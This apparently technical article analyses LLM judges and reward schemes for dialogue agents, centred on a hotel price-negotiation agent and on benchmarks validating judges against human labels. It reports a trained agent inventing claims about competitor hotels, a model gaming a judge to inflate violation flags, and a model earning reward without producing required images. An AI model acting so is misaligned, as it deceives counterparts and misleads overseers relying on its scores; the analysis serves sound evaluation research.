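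The judge alone handles two faults. The first is continuing to bargain after the hotel has agreed. The reward model is poorly suited to catching this because its preference data contain many negotiation scripts, and a model trained on them may bargain too much. The second is offering services outside the agent's job, such as dealing with a complaint or promising to call back, which an agent trained to be agreeable may start to do. Both faults are easy to describe in a sentence, so the team can correct them by editing the judge prompt.

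The rules handle faults that code can recognise without interpreting the call. Most use regular expressions, which are text patterns that a program searches for. The rules catch leaked reasoning (working notes that the model should have kept out of its reply), malformed output, mixed languages and phrases repeated from earlier in the call. They can also catch replies that are too long, which may be slow enough to time out on the phone.

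### Reading the judge prompt

The prompt first defines the judge's job as quality control on calls where the platform wants lower prices for its users. It adds that a recording may be incomplete. Unless the transcript contains an end-of-call marker, the judge should assume that the rest is missing and not penalise the agent for stopping early. This prevents wrong penalties in training, where the judge usually reads a call that is still in progress. It also means that the judge can't score progress over the whole call the way the airline's judge does with its four refund stages.

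Next comes the scoring procedure. The score starts at 0, and the judge deducts points for each fault. Its output is a single number, either zero or a negative integer. The deductions are as follows:

| Fault | Points |
|---|---|
| Ignores the representative's irritation and presses for a lower price | −5 |
| Doesn't press a calm representative for a lower price | −5 |
| Uses an internal term, such as "target" or "work order" | −5 each time |
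| Repeats filler such as "our side" more than twice in a sentence | −5 each time |
| Gives a reply that isn't fluent or doesn't fit what the hotel said | −5 |
| Goes beyond price negotiation, for example by connecting on WeChat | −20 |
| Offers or accepts a price above the acceptable one | −20 each time |
| Insists on the target after the hotel has offered less than that | −20 each time |
| Treats silence as agreement | −30 |
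| Keeps negotiating after the hotel has said yes | −30 |

The 5-point faults are mostly about style. The 20-point faults are compliance breaches, and the 30-point faults, which fall under progress, are misreadings of how far the negotiation has got.

The penalties only partly match the harm done. Treating silence as agreement could change a hotel's price without its permission, so a large penalty makes sense. Asking again after a clear yes is annoying and might lose the deal, but it seems less serious than accepting a price above the limit, which loses only 20 points. Asking again probably has the heavier penalty because the preference data push the agent so strongly towards more bargaining.

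One of the small deductions conflicts with the agent's instructions. If a calm representative refuses twice and the agent has used both of its attempts at persuasion, it is supposed to end the call, but the judge prompt deducts 5 points for not pressing a calm representative. The same can happen on a less urgent job, where the instructions tell the agent to ease off after a refusal. An exception in the judge prompt would fix both cases. The penalty is small, but it applies every time the situation comes up in training, and it always pushes the agent to press harder.

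A more serious gap is that the printed judge prompt has no deduction for fabricating information or promising direct gains, though the agent's instructions forbid both. According to those instructions, the agent knows only the target price and the current price. In one call that Zeng and colleagues present as a success, the agent has asked a hotel for 128 yuan and got no response. The trained agent then says that several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered their prices. Nothing in the printed part of the call supports this. The human-written answer for that turn only repeated the request, and Zeng and colleagues count the agent's version as better because it shows awareness of competitors.

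The printed prompt has no rule about invented claims, though the production version may. Without one, the judge won't deduct points for an invented claim, and the reward model may well give the agent a higher score if the claim is persuasive. A team adapting this prompt should add a deduction for any statement about competitors, bookings or demand that the agent had no way of knowing. The judge would then need the same information the agent had. It already needs the target and acceptable prices to apply the price rules.

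### Scoring one reply

Take an invented call with a target of 100 yuan and an acceptable price of 120. The agent has asked for 100 yuan for tomorrow's double room, and the transcript shows no response from the hotel. The agent then says:

> "Great, I'll set it to our target of 100 yuan. Add me on WeChat if you need anything else."

The agent loses 5 points for using the word "target" and 30 for treating silence as consent. It loses another 20 for the WeChat invitation, which goes beyond price negotiation, bringing the total to −55. The price is within the limit, so the price rules don't apply.

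A strict judge could reasonably reach −60, because the prompt also deducts 5 points for a reply that doesn't fit what the hotel said, and "Great" is an odd answer to silence. The prompt doesn't specify whether one mistake can count under two headings.

Because the judge returns only the total, a developer can't tell from "−55" which faults it found. Two breaches of the price limit and three style faults would give the same number. This makes the judge hard to check, though it may not matter for training, which needs only a number. If the judge listed the faults and code did the subtraction, the output would work for both training and checking.

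### From deductions to a reward

The judge's score is on a very different scale from the reward model's. If the reward model gave the invented reply 1.0 and the system simply added the two, the result would be −54, and the reward model's opinion would hardly count. REPO instead uses the deductions to scale the reward model's score. For a reward model score r and a total deduction of D points, up to 100, the reward works out as:

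$$R = r - |r| \cdot \frac{D}{n}, \qquad n = 100$$

A reward model could easily give the invented reply 1.0, because the reply is polite and sounds like the end of a successful call. With D = 55, the reward is then 1.0 − 0.55 = 0.45. If the reward model had given the reply −1.0, the reward would be −1.0 − 0.55 = −1.55. Because the formula uses an absolute value, the deduction lowers the reward in both cases. Without it, the agent's faults would raise the reward in the second case from −1.0 to −0.45.

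Even a deduction of 100 points reduces a positive reward to 0, so the judge can never make it negative. Only an exceptionally bad reply would lose the whole reward. The invented reply breaks three rules, including one of the two most serious, and still keeps almost half of its reward.

The judge also can't raise a score. It gives 0 to both a dull reply without faults and a brilliant one, so only the reward model can separate them. Although Zeng and colleagues describe the judge as assessing "emotional value", it can only detect where that is missing. This division of work is sensible if the reward model has learned to recognise good negotiation, but the judge can't compensate if it hasn't.

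### When a serious fault still pays

Suppose the agent could instead have responded to the silence by asking whether the representative was still on the line. This reply has no faults, and the reward model gives it 0.4, but the invented reply still scores higher, at 0.45. When both reward model scores are positive, a reply that loses 55 points beats a faultless one if its reward model score is more than about 2.2 times as high. A reply whose only fault is treating silence as consent needs a score only about 1.4 times as high.

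Other systems prevent this by letting certain faults override everything else, as eBay's judge does. *CARE* (2026) checks each reply against a set of hard rules and sets the reward to zero if the reply breaks any of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some criteria in its rubric as essential and sets the reward to zero if a reply fails one of them or only partly meets two.

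*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes the change in the judge's instructions. Each part of its rubric ends with a condition, such as delaying urgent medical care, that makes the reply fail that part whatever else it contains. The judge applies these conditions as it scores, so no formula has to change. But the scores for the parts are still added together, so a reply that fails one part can make up for it with high scores on the others.

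For Fliggy, an override seems right when a reply treats silence as consent, because changing a hotel's price without permission is unacceptable however charming the reply is. But multiplying the score by zero wouldn't work, because the team's reward model also gives negative scores. A reply that scored −1.0 would rise to 0, so it would be rewarded for breaking the rule. The team would have to give such replies a fixed low reward instead.

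### The penalty depends on where zero is

The penalty for a fault depends on the reward model's score, even though a fault such as treating silence as consent is equally wrong at any score. A deduction of 55 points lowers a score of 1.0 by 0.55 but a score of 0.05 by less than 0.03, and it has no effect on a score of 0.

This matters more because only the differences between a reward model's scores have a fixed meaning, not its zero. In REPO, adding the same amount to every score can change which reply wins. If the clean reply scores 0.4 and the invented one scores 1.0, the deduction cuts the 1.0 to 0.45, and the invented reply still wins. If both scores are 2 points higher, the clean reply has 2.4, and the deduction cuts the invented reply's 3.0 to 1.35. The clean reply now wins, although the reward model still prefers the invented one by 0.6.

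Teams therefore have to choose which score counts as zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the average for the model before training was 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running average, which moves the zero as the agent improves. Either would work with REPO's formula, but the choice would affect the judge's deductions late in training. With a fixed zero, an improving agent's scores would tend to rise, so the same fault would lead to a larger deduction. A moving zero would keep typical scores near 0, where the judge has least influence.

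### How an early fault switches the judge off

The judge scores all the agent's earlier turns before the new reply. If it finds any fault in them, it outputs 0 and doesn't score the new reply. Otherwise, it applies the deductions to the new reply.

The purpose is probably to keep the agent from losing points for mistakes that were already in the transcript. But a perfect reply also gets a 0. Suppose the agent had used "our side" three times in one sentence earlier in the invented call, which is a 5-point fault. The judge would then return 0 for the reply that deserves −55, and the reply would get a reward of 1.0 instead of 0.45.

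This problem affects long calls most. If each earlier turn has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and the chances are independent, then after five turns about 41% of calls contain at least one. The judge would return 0 for all of them. It would also return 0 whenever it wrongly found a fault, for example by deducting points from an agent that had correctly stopped pressing a calm representative. If the training method compares several replies to the same point in a call, the replies share the same history, so they all get 0 and the judge contributes nothing to the comparison.

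The most damaging faults tend to occur late in a call, since an agent can't ignore a hotel's yes until the hotel has given one. It would be better to tell the judge to always score the latest reply and to use the earlier turns only as context, which would still keep it from penalizing the agent for old mistakes.

### Counting one fault twice

The judge deducts 5 points for the word "target". A regular expression can find the same word, and Zeng and colleagues say that their rules check guardrails and numbers as well as formatting. But their more detailed list of faults assigns only formatting problems to the rules, so it is unclear whether any rule covers banned words. If a rule also deducts 5 points for the word, the invented reply loses 60 points in total and its reward falls to 0.40. The reward model has probably learned to penalize such words too, because some of its preference data target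 them.

Counting a fault twice makes the penalties in the prompt misleading. Someone who reads "−5" can't know how many points the agent loses in practice for using the word, and removing the line from the judge prompt might not remove the penalty. Each fault should have one scorer unless there is a reason for two. For banned words, that should usually be code, which gives the same answer every time. The exceptions are ordinary words on the banned list, such as "acceptable". An agent that asks "Would that be acceptable?" hasn't revealed anything, and a judge is more likely to recognise this than a pattern is.

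### Did the trained agent get better?

Zeng and colleagues compared REPO with several other ways of training the same kind of agent. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written answers. DPO trains it directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms. OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

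A task expert, a linguist and a computer scientist agreed on a rating for each agent on 30 real conversations, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent). They also noted whether each conversation contained at least one excellent reply. They then tested the agents on 45 "bad cases", difficult calls chosen to expose known failures, and recorded whether each agent fixed the problem and whether the fix caused new ones.

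| Method | Average rating | Conversations with an excellent reply (of 30) | Bad cases fixed (of 45) | Clean fixes (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.33 | 3 | 39 | 15 |
| DPO | 3.80 | 10 | 42 | 18 |
| GRPO | 4.30 | 13 | 32 | 20 |
| REPO | 4.63 | 20 | 42 | 34 |

Before any of this training, the model averaged 3.43 and produced an excellent reply in 4 of the 30 conversations. REPO averaged 0.33 points higher than GRPO, which had the next-best ratings, and produced an excellent reply in seven more conversations. A rating of 4 means "no issues", so GRPO's agent was already good. With only 30 conversations, some of REPO's lead could be chance.

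The bad cases give stronger evidence. REPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning each fixed 93.33% of them, but REPO had more clean fixes. It fixed 34 of the 45 cases cleanly, compared with 14 for supervised fine-tuning. Another 19 of supervised fine-tuning's fixes introduced a major problem, compared with 2 of REPO's. The judge and the rules may have removed faults that the other methods left in, but the same pattern would appear if REPO's agent were better in general.

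Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-5 evaluate the agents by answering four yes/no questions about each conversation, covering fluency, procedure, persuasion and scope. On ordinary calls, the stronger methods all scored close to the maximum on procedure and scope, and REPO stood out mainly on persuasion. On the bad cases, REPO led the next best method on persuasion by 16 percentage points, but still passed only a little over 60% of the time.

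Those questions aren't fully independent of the training. They cover several of the same faults as the judge prompt, including treating silence as consent and connecting on WeChat, so an agent trained to satisfy the judge should do well on them. This affects the persuasion results less, because the judge prompt barely covers persuasion.

In a separate check, DeepSeek-R1 scored the agent's persuasiveness on 20 conversations at successive points in training, and the scores rose by about 14 points out of 100. The judge's prompt gives evidence and data a weight of 10, but compliance and truthfulness together a weight of only 5. An agent that invented a convincing fact about nearby hotels could therefore gain more points for evidence than it lost for being untruthful.

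### The live test and the missing comparison

In their largest test, Zeng and colleagues compared the REPO agent with an intent-driven dialogue system over 9,653 real conversations in production. Intent-driven systems are an older kind of software that classifies what the other person wants and responds accordingly. REPO's response rate was 12.14 percentage points higher, and its task success rate was 5.94 points higher (p < 0.001).

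This is good evidence that the new agent was worth deploying, since it got more hotels to lower their prices. It is very weak evidence about the judge, because the older system differed from REPO in almost everything, including whether a language model wrote the replies. An agent trained with the reward model alone might have produced much of the gain.

No run removes only the judge, so its share of the improvement is unknown. To measure it, the team would have to train the agent again with the reward model and the rules but without the judge. The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the judge's effect either, because it tests REPO's three-part reward together with the formula for combining the parts.

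*LLM-I* (2025) reports such runs for a system that creates answers combining text and images. The system was trained with rules and two model judges, one for text and one that can also interpret images. Removing the rules lowered the overall score from 8.18 to 4.76, because the model learned to get a high reward without producing any images. Removing either judge lowered the score less, probably because the two judges overlapped.

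Fliggy's judge and the reward model both cover tactics, procedure and prices, so removing the judge might make little difference in those areas. Its removal would more likely hurt calls where the hotel has already agreed or asks for something outside the agent's job, because no other scorer is meant to catch the faults specific to those calls.

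## Checking the judge against human labels

A language model judge can produce wrong verdicts even when its rubric is clear to everyone who reads it. To check for this, a team has people label some of the same dialogues and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts.

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can give consistent labels that often disagree with human ones. The judge decided whether a flight-booking agent had broken any of four rules, such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. On repeated runs over 50 conversations, it gave the same label more than 90% of the time. But of the 207 verdicts checked against human labels, only 39.6% matched.

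### Choosing dialogues that contain failures

If the agent promises a forbidden card refund in 3% of the airline's refund chats, a random sample of 100 chats would contain about three such promises, far too few to measure how often the judge misses them.

A judge can match most human labels and still miss most violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares a panel of three models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) with human labels on 30 runs from an agent benchmark. The panel matched the human verdict on 24 runs but found only one of the five violations that people had found. A judge that passed every run would have matched on 25, because people found no violation in those runs.

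The airline therefore has to look for failures. It can check complaints, refunds that staff later reversed, and chats containing phrases like "back on your card". It can also check the chats the judge flagged, but these leave out any failures the judge missed, so people also have to label a random sample of the chats it passed.

Say the judge flags 60 of 2,000 chats, and people confirm that 45 of the 60 are violations. They also label 200 of the 1,940 chats that the judge passed and find two violations. That 1% rate suggests about 19 missed violations in all, so the judge catches roughly 45 out of 64, or 70%. This estimate is very rough because the sample contains only two misses. The judge could plausibly have missed anywhere from 2 to 69 violations, which would put the share it caught anywhere from 39% to 95%. Labelling more of the passed chats would narrow the range.

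A sample with extra failures also makes the judge's flags look more reliable than they are. Suppose a judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant chats. If half the chats in the sample are violations, 94% of its flags are correct. In live traffic with 3% violations, only 33% of its flags are correct, because the judge has many more compliant chats to flag by mistake.

The sample should also cover different kinds of dialogue. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research integrity, audited 200 responses from each of five ways of framing a request. Agreement was lowest on the covert framing, both among people and between people and judges, which an overall average would have hidden. The airline could divide its chats by ticket type and reason for cancelling.

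### Comparing people with each other first

Two or more people then label each criterion separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team first checks how well these people agree with each other, because a judge can't be expected to match a standard that people don't share. If they often disagree, the team should fix the rubric before testing the judge. Once agreement is good enough, the labelers settle the remaining disagreements by discussion, or another person decides.

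In the *SciIntBench* audit, three annotators agreed unanimously on 88.3% of responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.878. GPT-5.5 matched the majority label on 90.8% (kappa 0.857) and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5% (0.868). The judges therefore agreed with the human majority about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because the majority label of three annotators varies less than the labels of any one annotator. Claude's figure omits 24 responses for which it gave no valid verdict.

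Mishra and colleagues had two people label 208 cases, and the two disagreed on only one, for a kappa of 0.985. Both labelers had helped write the paper and knew the rules well, so two ordinary employees might agree less. Still, unclear rules probably don't explain the judge's poor results.

Human labels can also be wrong. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compares a GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts on customer support answers with labels from the company's quality team. The team used live back-office data and full customer records, while the judge had the agent's business rules, retrieved documents and tool results. A review covered 124 answers that both had flagged and that the judge had faulted only for breaking a response requirement. In 69 of them, the violation was real, but the team had missed it and flagged the answer because the interface had garbled a currency.

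Those 69 cases count as agreement even though the people and the judge flagged different problems. Both should therefore work from the same evidence and record the turn and the reason for each violation. Someone should also review a sample of the disagreements before counting them as the judge's mistakes.

### Misses and false alarms for each criterion

With agreed labels, the judge's verdicts fall into four groups. Mishra and colleagues report these counts for their four rules together:

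| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations, or 90%, which would look excellent if reported alone. But it also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases, so only 24% of its flags were correct. Its agreement with the human labels was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.084).

The accuracy of the judge's flags varied widely by rule. Its flags were correct 65% of the time for not mentioning an upgrade, 18% for revealing internal pricing and 12% for not suggesting a return flight. None were correct for changing a booking without confirmation, the most serious of the four violations. The agent almost never changed a booking in these tests, so the judge was apparently flagging turns where there was nothing to confirm. Its prompt allowed only "violation" and "no violation", and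 adding a "not applicable" verdict might have prevented some of these errors.

These false alarms also affected training. Mishra and colleagues were using the judge to train another model to pose as a customer and provoke violations. In one training run, the judge's flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a check written in code confirmed none of them. This is reward gaming, and nobody would have noticed it from the judge's scores alone. The researchers later rescored all their results with code.

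Style and teaching criteria also need separate agreement figures. *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, a 2025 pilot study by Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis, compared ratings from twelve people with those from LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. The dialogues were between a student and a Socratic tutor, which is supposed to ask questions instead of giving answers. Average kappa was about 0.97 for an encouraging tone and 0.83 for guidance on the next step, but only 0.39 for natural conversation. Median kappa was about 0.20 for recognising that the student had made a mistake.

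The study is too small to establish that tone is easier to judge than whether a tutor has noticed an error, though this is plausible. It used only six dialogue excerpts, totalling 90 turns, which GPT-4o wrote. With six yes/no verdicts split evenly, one disagreement lowers kappa from 1 to 0.67. Pauzi and colleagues also don't report how well the twelve people agreed, so the low figures may reflect a vague question as much as a weak judge.

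### Correcting the violation rate, and why a new agent needs new labels

The two error rates can be used to correct the judge's count. If the judge catches a share c of violations and wrongly flags a share f of compliant chats, then:

$$\text{true violation rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{c - f}$$

If the judge flags 12% of chats, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant chats, the estimated violation rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. The formula works only while the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate stay the same, and both can change when the agent changes.

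In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested four judges on 1,240 τ-bench conversations by two older agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. τ-bench is a set of airline and retail support tasks in which code checks whether the final database is correct. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of them, but it rejected 79% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was more balanced, with both error rates between 25% and 28%.

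On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's according to the database check, but 17.8 points lower according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. A likely reason is a rule in the τ-bench policy that forbids an agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. The database check doesn't test for this. All of Claude's conversations broke the rule, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its explanations for rejecting successful Claude conversations.

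GPT-6 Sol may have been right about those violations, but the prompt asked for one verdict on both the task and the policy, so a policy violation looked like a failure to make progress on the task. Separate criteria would have shown that Claude completed more tasks and broke this rule more often.

Li also corrected each agent's success rate with error rates measured on the other agent. In all 16 comparisons, the corrected rate was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. A company that changes the model behind its agent therefore needs to label some of the new agent's dialogues, even if the judge and its prompt stay the same.

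### CompliBench: testing judges on planted violations

Labelling every turn of a long dialogue against a full set of rules takes a lot of work. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this work in *CompliBench* by planting the violations themselves. Their benchmark has 318 simulated dialogues: 85 in airline support, 111 in healthcare and 122 in insurance. On average, a dialogue has 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

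The first guidelines came from real companies, with identifying details removed, and a language model then wrote more. Some guidelines, such as showing empathy, apply throughout a call. Others are steps in a procedure or apply only under a condition, such as transferring a customer who asks for a human.

To plant a violation, a model rewrites a guideline so that following the new version breaks the original. If the original permits at most three options, for example, changing it to "offer only two" doesn't work, because an agent that offers two still complies with the original. The difference must also be visible in the text. For each dialogue, Yang and colleagues replaced 30% of the procedure's steps with altered versions, and half the time they also replaced one conditional guideline.

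The agent then talks to a simulated customer, who steers the conversation towards the altered guidelines. Before each reply, another model selects the guideline that applies, and the agent follows it. If that guideline is an altered one, the turn counts as a violation. Several judges decide by majority vote whether the reply follows the selected guideline, and the agent tries again if it doesn't. The judge under test receives the dialogue and the original guidelines. For every agent turn, it must name the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent broke it.

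Yang and colleagues report three measures. Strict guideline accuracy is the share of compliant turns for which the judge names the right guideline and finds no violation. Violation detection accuracy is the share of violating turns that the judge flags, even if it names the wrong guideline. Conversation-level accuracy is the share of dialogues in which the judge gets both the guideline and the verdict right on every turn. The table gives percentages for healthcare, insurance and airline support, in that order. The last row shows results for a small judge that they trained.

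| Judge | Strict guideline accuracy | Violation detection | Conversation-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.9 / 91.9 / 91.7 | 77.7 / 83.9 / 81.1 | 28.4 / 30.0 / 47.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4 / 91.7 / 87.7 | 94.8 / 95.3 / 90.6 | 57.1 / 51.3 / 49.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3 / 85.7 / 78.2 | 90.4 / 88.9 / 81.8 | 39.4 / 28.8 / 21.2 |
| Trained 8B judge | 87.1 / 89.1 / 88.6 | 88.7 / 86.6 / 88.5 | 45.7 / 39.4 / 51.5 |

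Gemini 3 Pro missed 5% to 9% of the violations and GPT-5 missed 16% to 22%. The benchmark doesn't report false alarms separately, because strict guideline accuracy also falls when a judge correctly finds no violation but names the wrong guideline. This is a serious omission for a company deciding whether to trust a judge's flags.

CompliBench dates from April 2026, and newer models seem to have no published scores on it. Li's results for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that newer judges can still make many errors on support dialogues, although the two tests measure different things.

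### Why so few whole dialogues are right

The conversation-level figures look bad mainly because errors add up over the turns. If a judge is right on 95% of turns and its errors are independent, its chance of judging every turn correctly in a 16.6-turn dialogue is 0.95^16.6, or about 43%.

The judge labels only the agent's turns, though. The percentages that Yang and colleagues report imply about nine agent turns per dialogue, so the figure of 16.6 turns probably counts both speakers. If errors are independent, a judge that is right on 95% of turns would label all nine correctly in about 63% of dialogues. GPT-5 was right on roughly 89% of agent turns, which gives 35% by the same calculation, and its actual average over the three domains was also about 35%.

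A company that wants to know how often its agent breaks the refund rule needs the judge's miss and false alarm rates for that rule, but doesn't need the judge to be right on every turn of every dialogue. Conversation-level accuracy matters more if a person will use the judge's full record of a call, for example to discipline an employee.

### How hard and how reliable the planted violations are

Yang and colleagues chose hard-to-spot violations. They kept an altered guideline only if one judge confirmed that it had changed the agent's behaviour and another judge missed the violation. The results therefore don't show how often GPT-5 would miss ordinary violations, though it would probably miss them less often. The filter could also have made the ranking unfair if the judge used for filtering was related to one of the models tested.

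The same filter may have let in some turns that aren't violations, since a judge that finds nothing wrong may be right. Yang and colleagues had one expert check 100 altered guidelines from the airline domain, and the expert agreed with the filtering judge on 84. To assess the labels, we would need to know how many of the guidelines that passed the filter were real violations in the expert's view, but they don't report this.

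The expert also checked 100 finished agent turns and agreed with the judge's earlier verdict on 95 of them. Most of those turns followed their guideline, so high agreement was likely anyway. Yang and colleagues give this imbalance as a reason for reporting raw accuracy instead of kappa, but it also makes the 95% agreement less informative.

Some of CompliBench's published examples are debatable. One guideline requires the agent to transfer a customer with a damaged wheelchair "to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent started taking the claim itself, and GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow. CompliBench counts that as a missed violation, but it doesn't include a measure of how well people agree on its labels.

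*INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues) offers a more realistic test. It includes 50 real calls that an AI agent made to insurance representatives, as well as 1,000 synthetic ones. The real calls average 71 turns, so a judge has far more text to search for each violation.

### What GPT-5 got wrong

Yang and colleagues reviewed 464 of GPT-5's errors by hand. In 299 (64%), GPT-5 had matched the turn to the wrong guideline or the wrong step. This was the main problem on both compliant turns (57% of errors) and violating turns (70%). GPT-5 could still reach the right verdict on a compliant turn. In one call, the agent transferred a customer to a human and then said a polite goodbye. GPT-5 correctly found no violation but matched the goodbye to the transfer rule instead of the rule for ending calls. The mistake was more harmful on violating turns. The agent's wrong action often looked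 like a correct action from another step, so GPT-5 matched it to that step and missed the violation.

The remaining errors went in opposite directions. On compliant turns, GPT-5 tended to be too strict and invented requirements. For example, a customer asked for copies of some documents by email, and the agent asked for the email address. GPT-5 flagged the agent for not asking whether the customer preferred email or a text message, although the customer had already chosen email. In another call, a customer asked to cancel a policy "today" and the agent recorded the date as 15 June 2024. GPT-5 flagged the date as arbitrary, perhaps because it didn't have the date of the call.

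GPT-5 was too lenient on violating turns. In 16% of its errors on these turns, it accepted an action that resembled the required one, such as continuing to help a customer who should have been transferred. In another 13%, it overlooked clear evidence, such as a missing request to upload a document.

The airline's rubric should avoid many of the matching errors, because it gives the judge one rule at a time and describes when that rule applies. In CompliBench, the judge gets a whole document and has to find the right rule. To address the other errors, the judge prompt should include the date of the chat, a note that a passenger may already have supplied a required detail, and examples of actions that look similar but don't count.

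### A small trained judge and nine reward models

The trained judge in the table is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 airline examples from their pipeline. GPT-5 received the correct labels and wrote reasoning that led to them, and Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce that reasoning.

Before training, Qwen3-8B flagged only 26% to 32% of violations and judged fewer than 2% of whole dialogues correctly. After training, it beat GPT-5 on violation detection and conversation-level accuracy in all three domains, including healthcare and insurance, which weren't in its training data. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Qwen3-8B in those two domains.

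This is a large gain from a small amount of data. But the training and test dialogues came from the same pipeline, so the model may have partly learned what these planted violations look like. A company would have to test such a judge on real calls with human labels before relying on it.

Reward models did much worse, even on an easier version of the task that only required labeling each turn as compliant or not. Of the nine that Yang and colleagues tested, the best got 37.8% of whole airline dialogues right, and none reached 15% in healthcare or insurance. Most strongly favored one label. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B passed 95% to 97% of compliant turns but caught only 35% to 47% of violations. A smaller model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, caught 90% to 96% of violations but also flagged at least three-quarters of compliant turns.

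Yang and colleagues suggest that these models do badly because their training data consist mostly of preferences between single replies. That is plausible, but the test also put four of the nine at a disadvantage. These four output only a number, and a turn counted as a violation if its score was negative. A score of zero has no fixed meaning in a reward model, so a different cut-off might have given better results. It would have been fairer to choose each model's cut-off using a separate set of labelled dialogues.

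### LLM-Rubric: predicting individual raters

All the methods so far require settling human disagreement before testing the judge, but some disagreement about style and satisfaction may be legitimate. One person gives a 4 to any dialogue without a serious fault, while another almost never gives one. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) tried to predict each person's scores separately. Their judge, GPT-3.5, is long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on that model.

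The judge answers nine questions about a dialogue with an IT help assistant, each in a separate call. Eight cover specific qualities, such as naturalness, citations and conciseness. For the ninth, the judge rates how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. As in *G-Eval*, the method uses the probability of every possible answer, but it feeds the probabilities from all nine questions into a small neural network instead of using them to compute an average score.

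Some of the network's weights are shared by all raters, and others are specific to one rater. For each rater, the network outputs the probability of each possible score, and its prediction is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. For example, the network might learn that one rater marks dialogues down for missing citations and another doesn't. From the same nine answers, it could then predict a satisfaction score of 2.3 for the first rater and 3.1 for the second.

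Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 simulated dialogues. They tested it on 223 real conversations, in which 13 of those annotators used the assistant and then rated their own dialogues. The error is reported as root mean square error, a typical distance between the predicted and actual scores that gives extra weight to large misses.

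| Prediction of satisfaction (1–4) | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average training score | 0.82 | none |
| Judge's direct answer, averaged over its probabilities | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Direct answer adjusted for each rater | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric, all nine questions | 0.422 | 0.350 |

Asking GPT-3.5 directly was worse than always guessing the average. Using all nine questions roughly halved the error. Questions about citations were especially useful. Removing the question about whether citations were present raised the error to 0.573 and lowered the correlation to 0.075. The question about redundancy made almost no difference.

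The correlation is modest, lower than the low error would suggest. Over a single set of ratings, a model with half the error of a constant guess would normally have a correlation of at least 0.86. The reported correlations may be averages over individual raters. If so, much of the improvement came from learning which raters give high scores, and less from telling good dialogues from bad ones. The rise in error to 0.601 without rater-specific weights is consistent with this.

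The judge's answers limited performance more than the network did. When the network also received the rater's own answers to the other eight questions, the correlation between its predictions and satisfaction rose to 0.717. A stronger judge might help considerably.

For the airline, the method could make sense for style, if the company has a stable group of raters and wants to know how different people would react. It is a poor choice for the refund rule, because whether the agent promised a forbidden refund should have one answer, and it doesn't help to predict that a lenient rater would overlook the promise.

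LLM-Rubric seems to have no direct successor, but later work has also tried to bring judges closer to human ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling trained judges' scores to fit human scores was not enough on community health criteria, and that the improvement depended on including human-rated examples in the prompt. Including examples is easier for most teams than training a network for each rater, but any dialogue included as an example has to be removed from the set used to check the judge.

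## Why the same dialogue gets different scores

In one of the airline's refund chats, the agent tells a passenger with a non-refundable ticket, "You'll have it back by Friday." On Monday the judge fails the chat for promising a card refund, and on Tuesday it passes the same chat. The judge's output may vary between runs even when nothing has changed, or someone may have reworded the judge prompt or switched to a newer model. When the judge compares two replies, swapping their order can also change the verdict. Each of these causes needs its own test, because fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

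### Plain repeats

The simplest test is to send the same judge prompt many times and count the verdicts. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. If the judge fails the Friday chat in 32 of 50 runs and passes it in 18, the flip rate is 36%.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare a pair of answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. The average flip rate was 13.6%, meaning that about one verdict in seven differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks, but GPT-4o mini never changed its verdict on eight others, and GPT-4.1 mini never did on ten. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1 mini gave its most common verdict in only 44% of the runs, a flip rate of 56%. The rate can exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

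These rates are probably higher than most teams would get on ordinary dialogues. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and when the judges rated the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the two answers also changed at random between runs, so some of the flips may be order effects.

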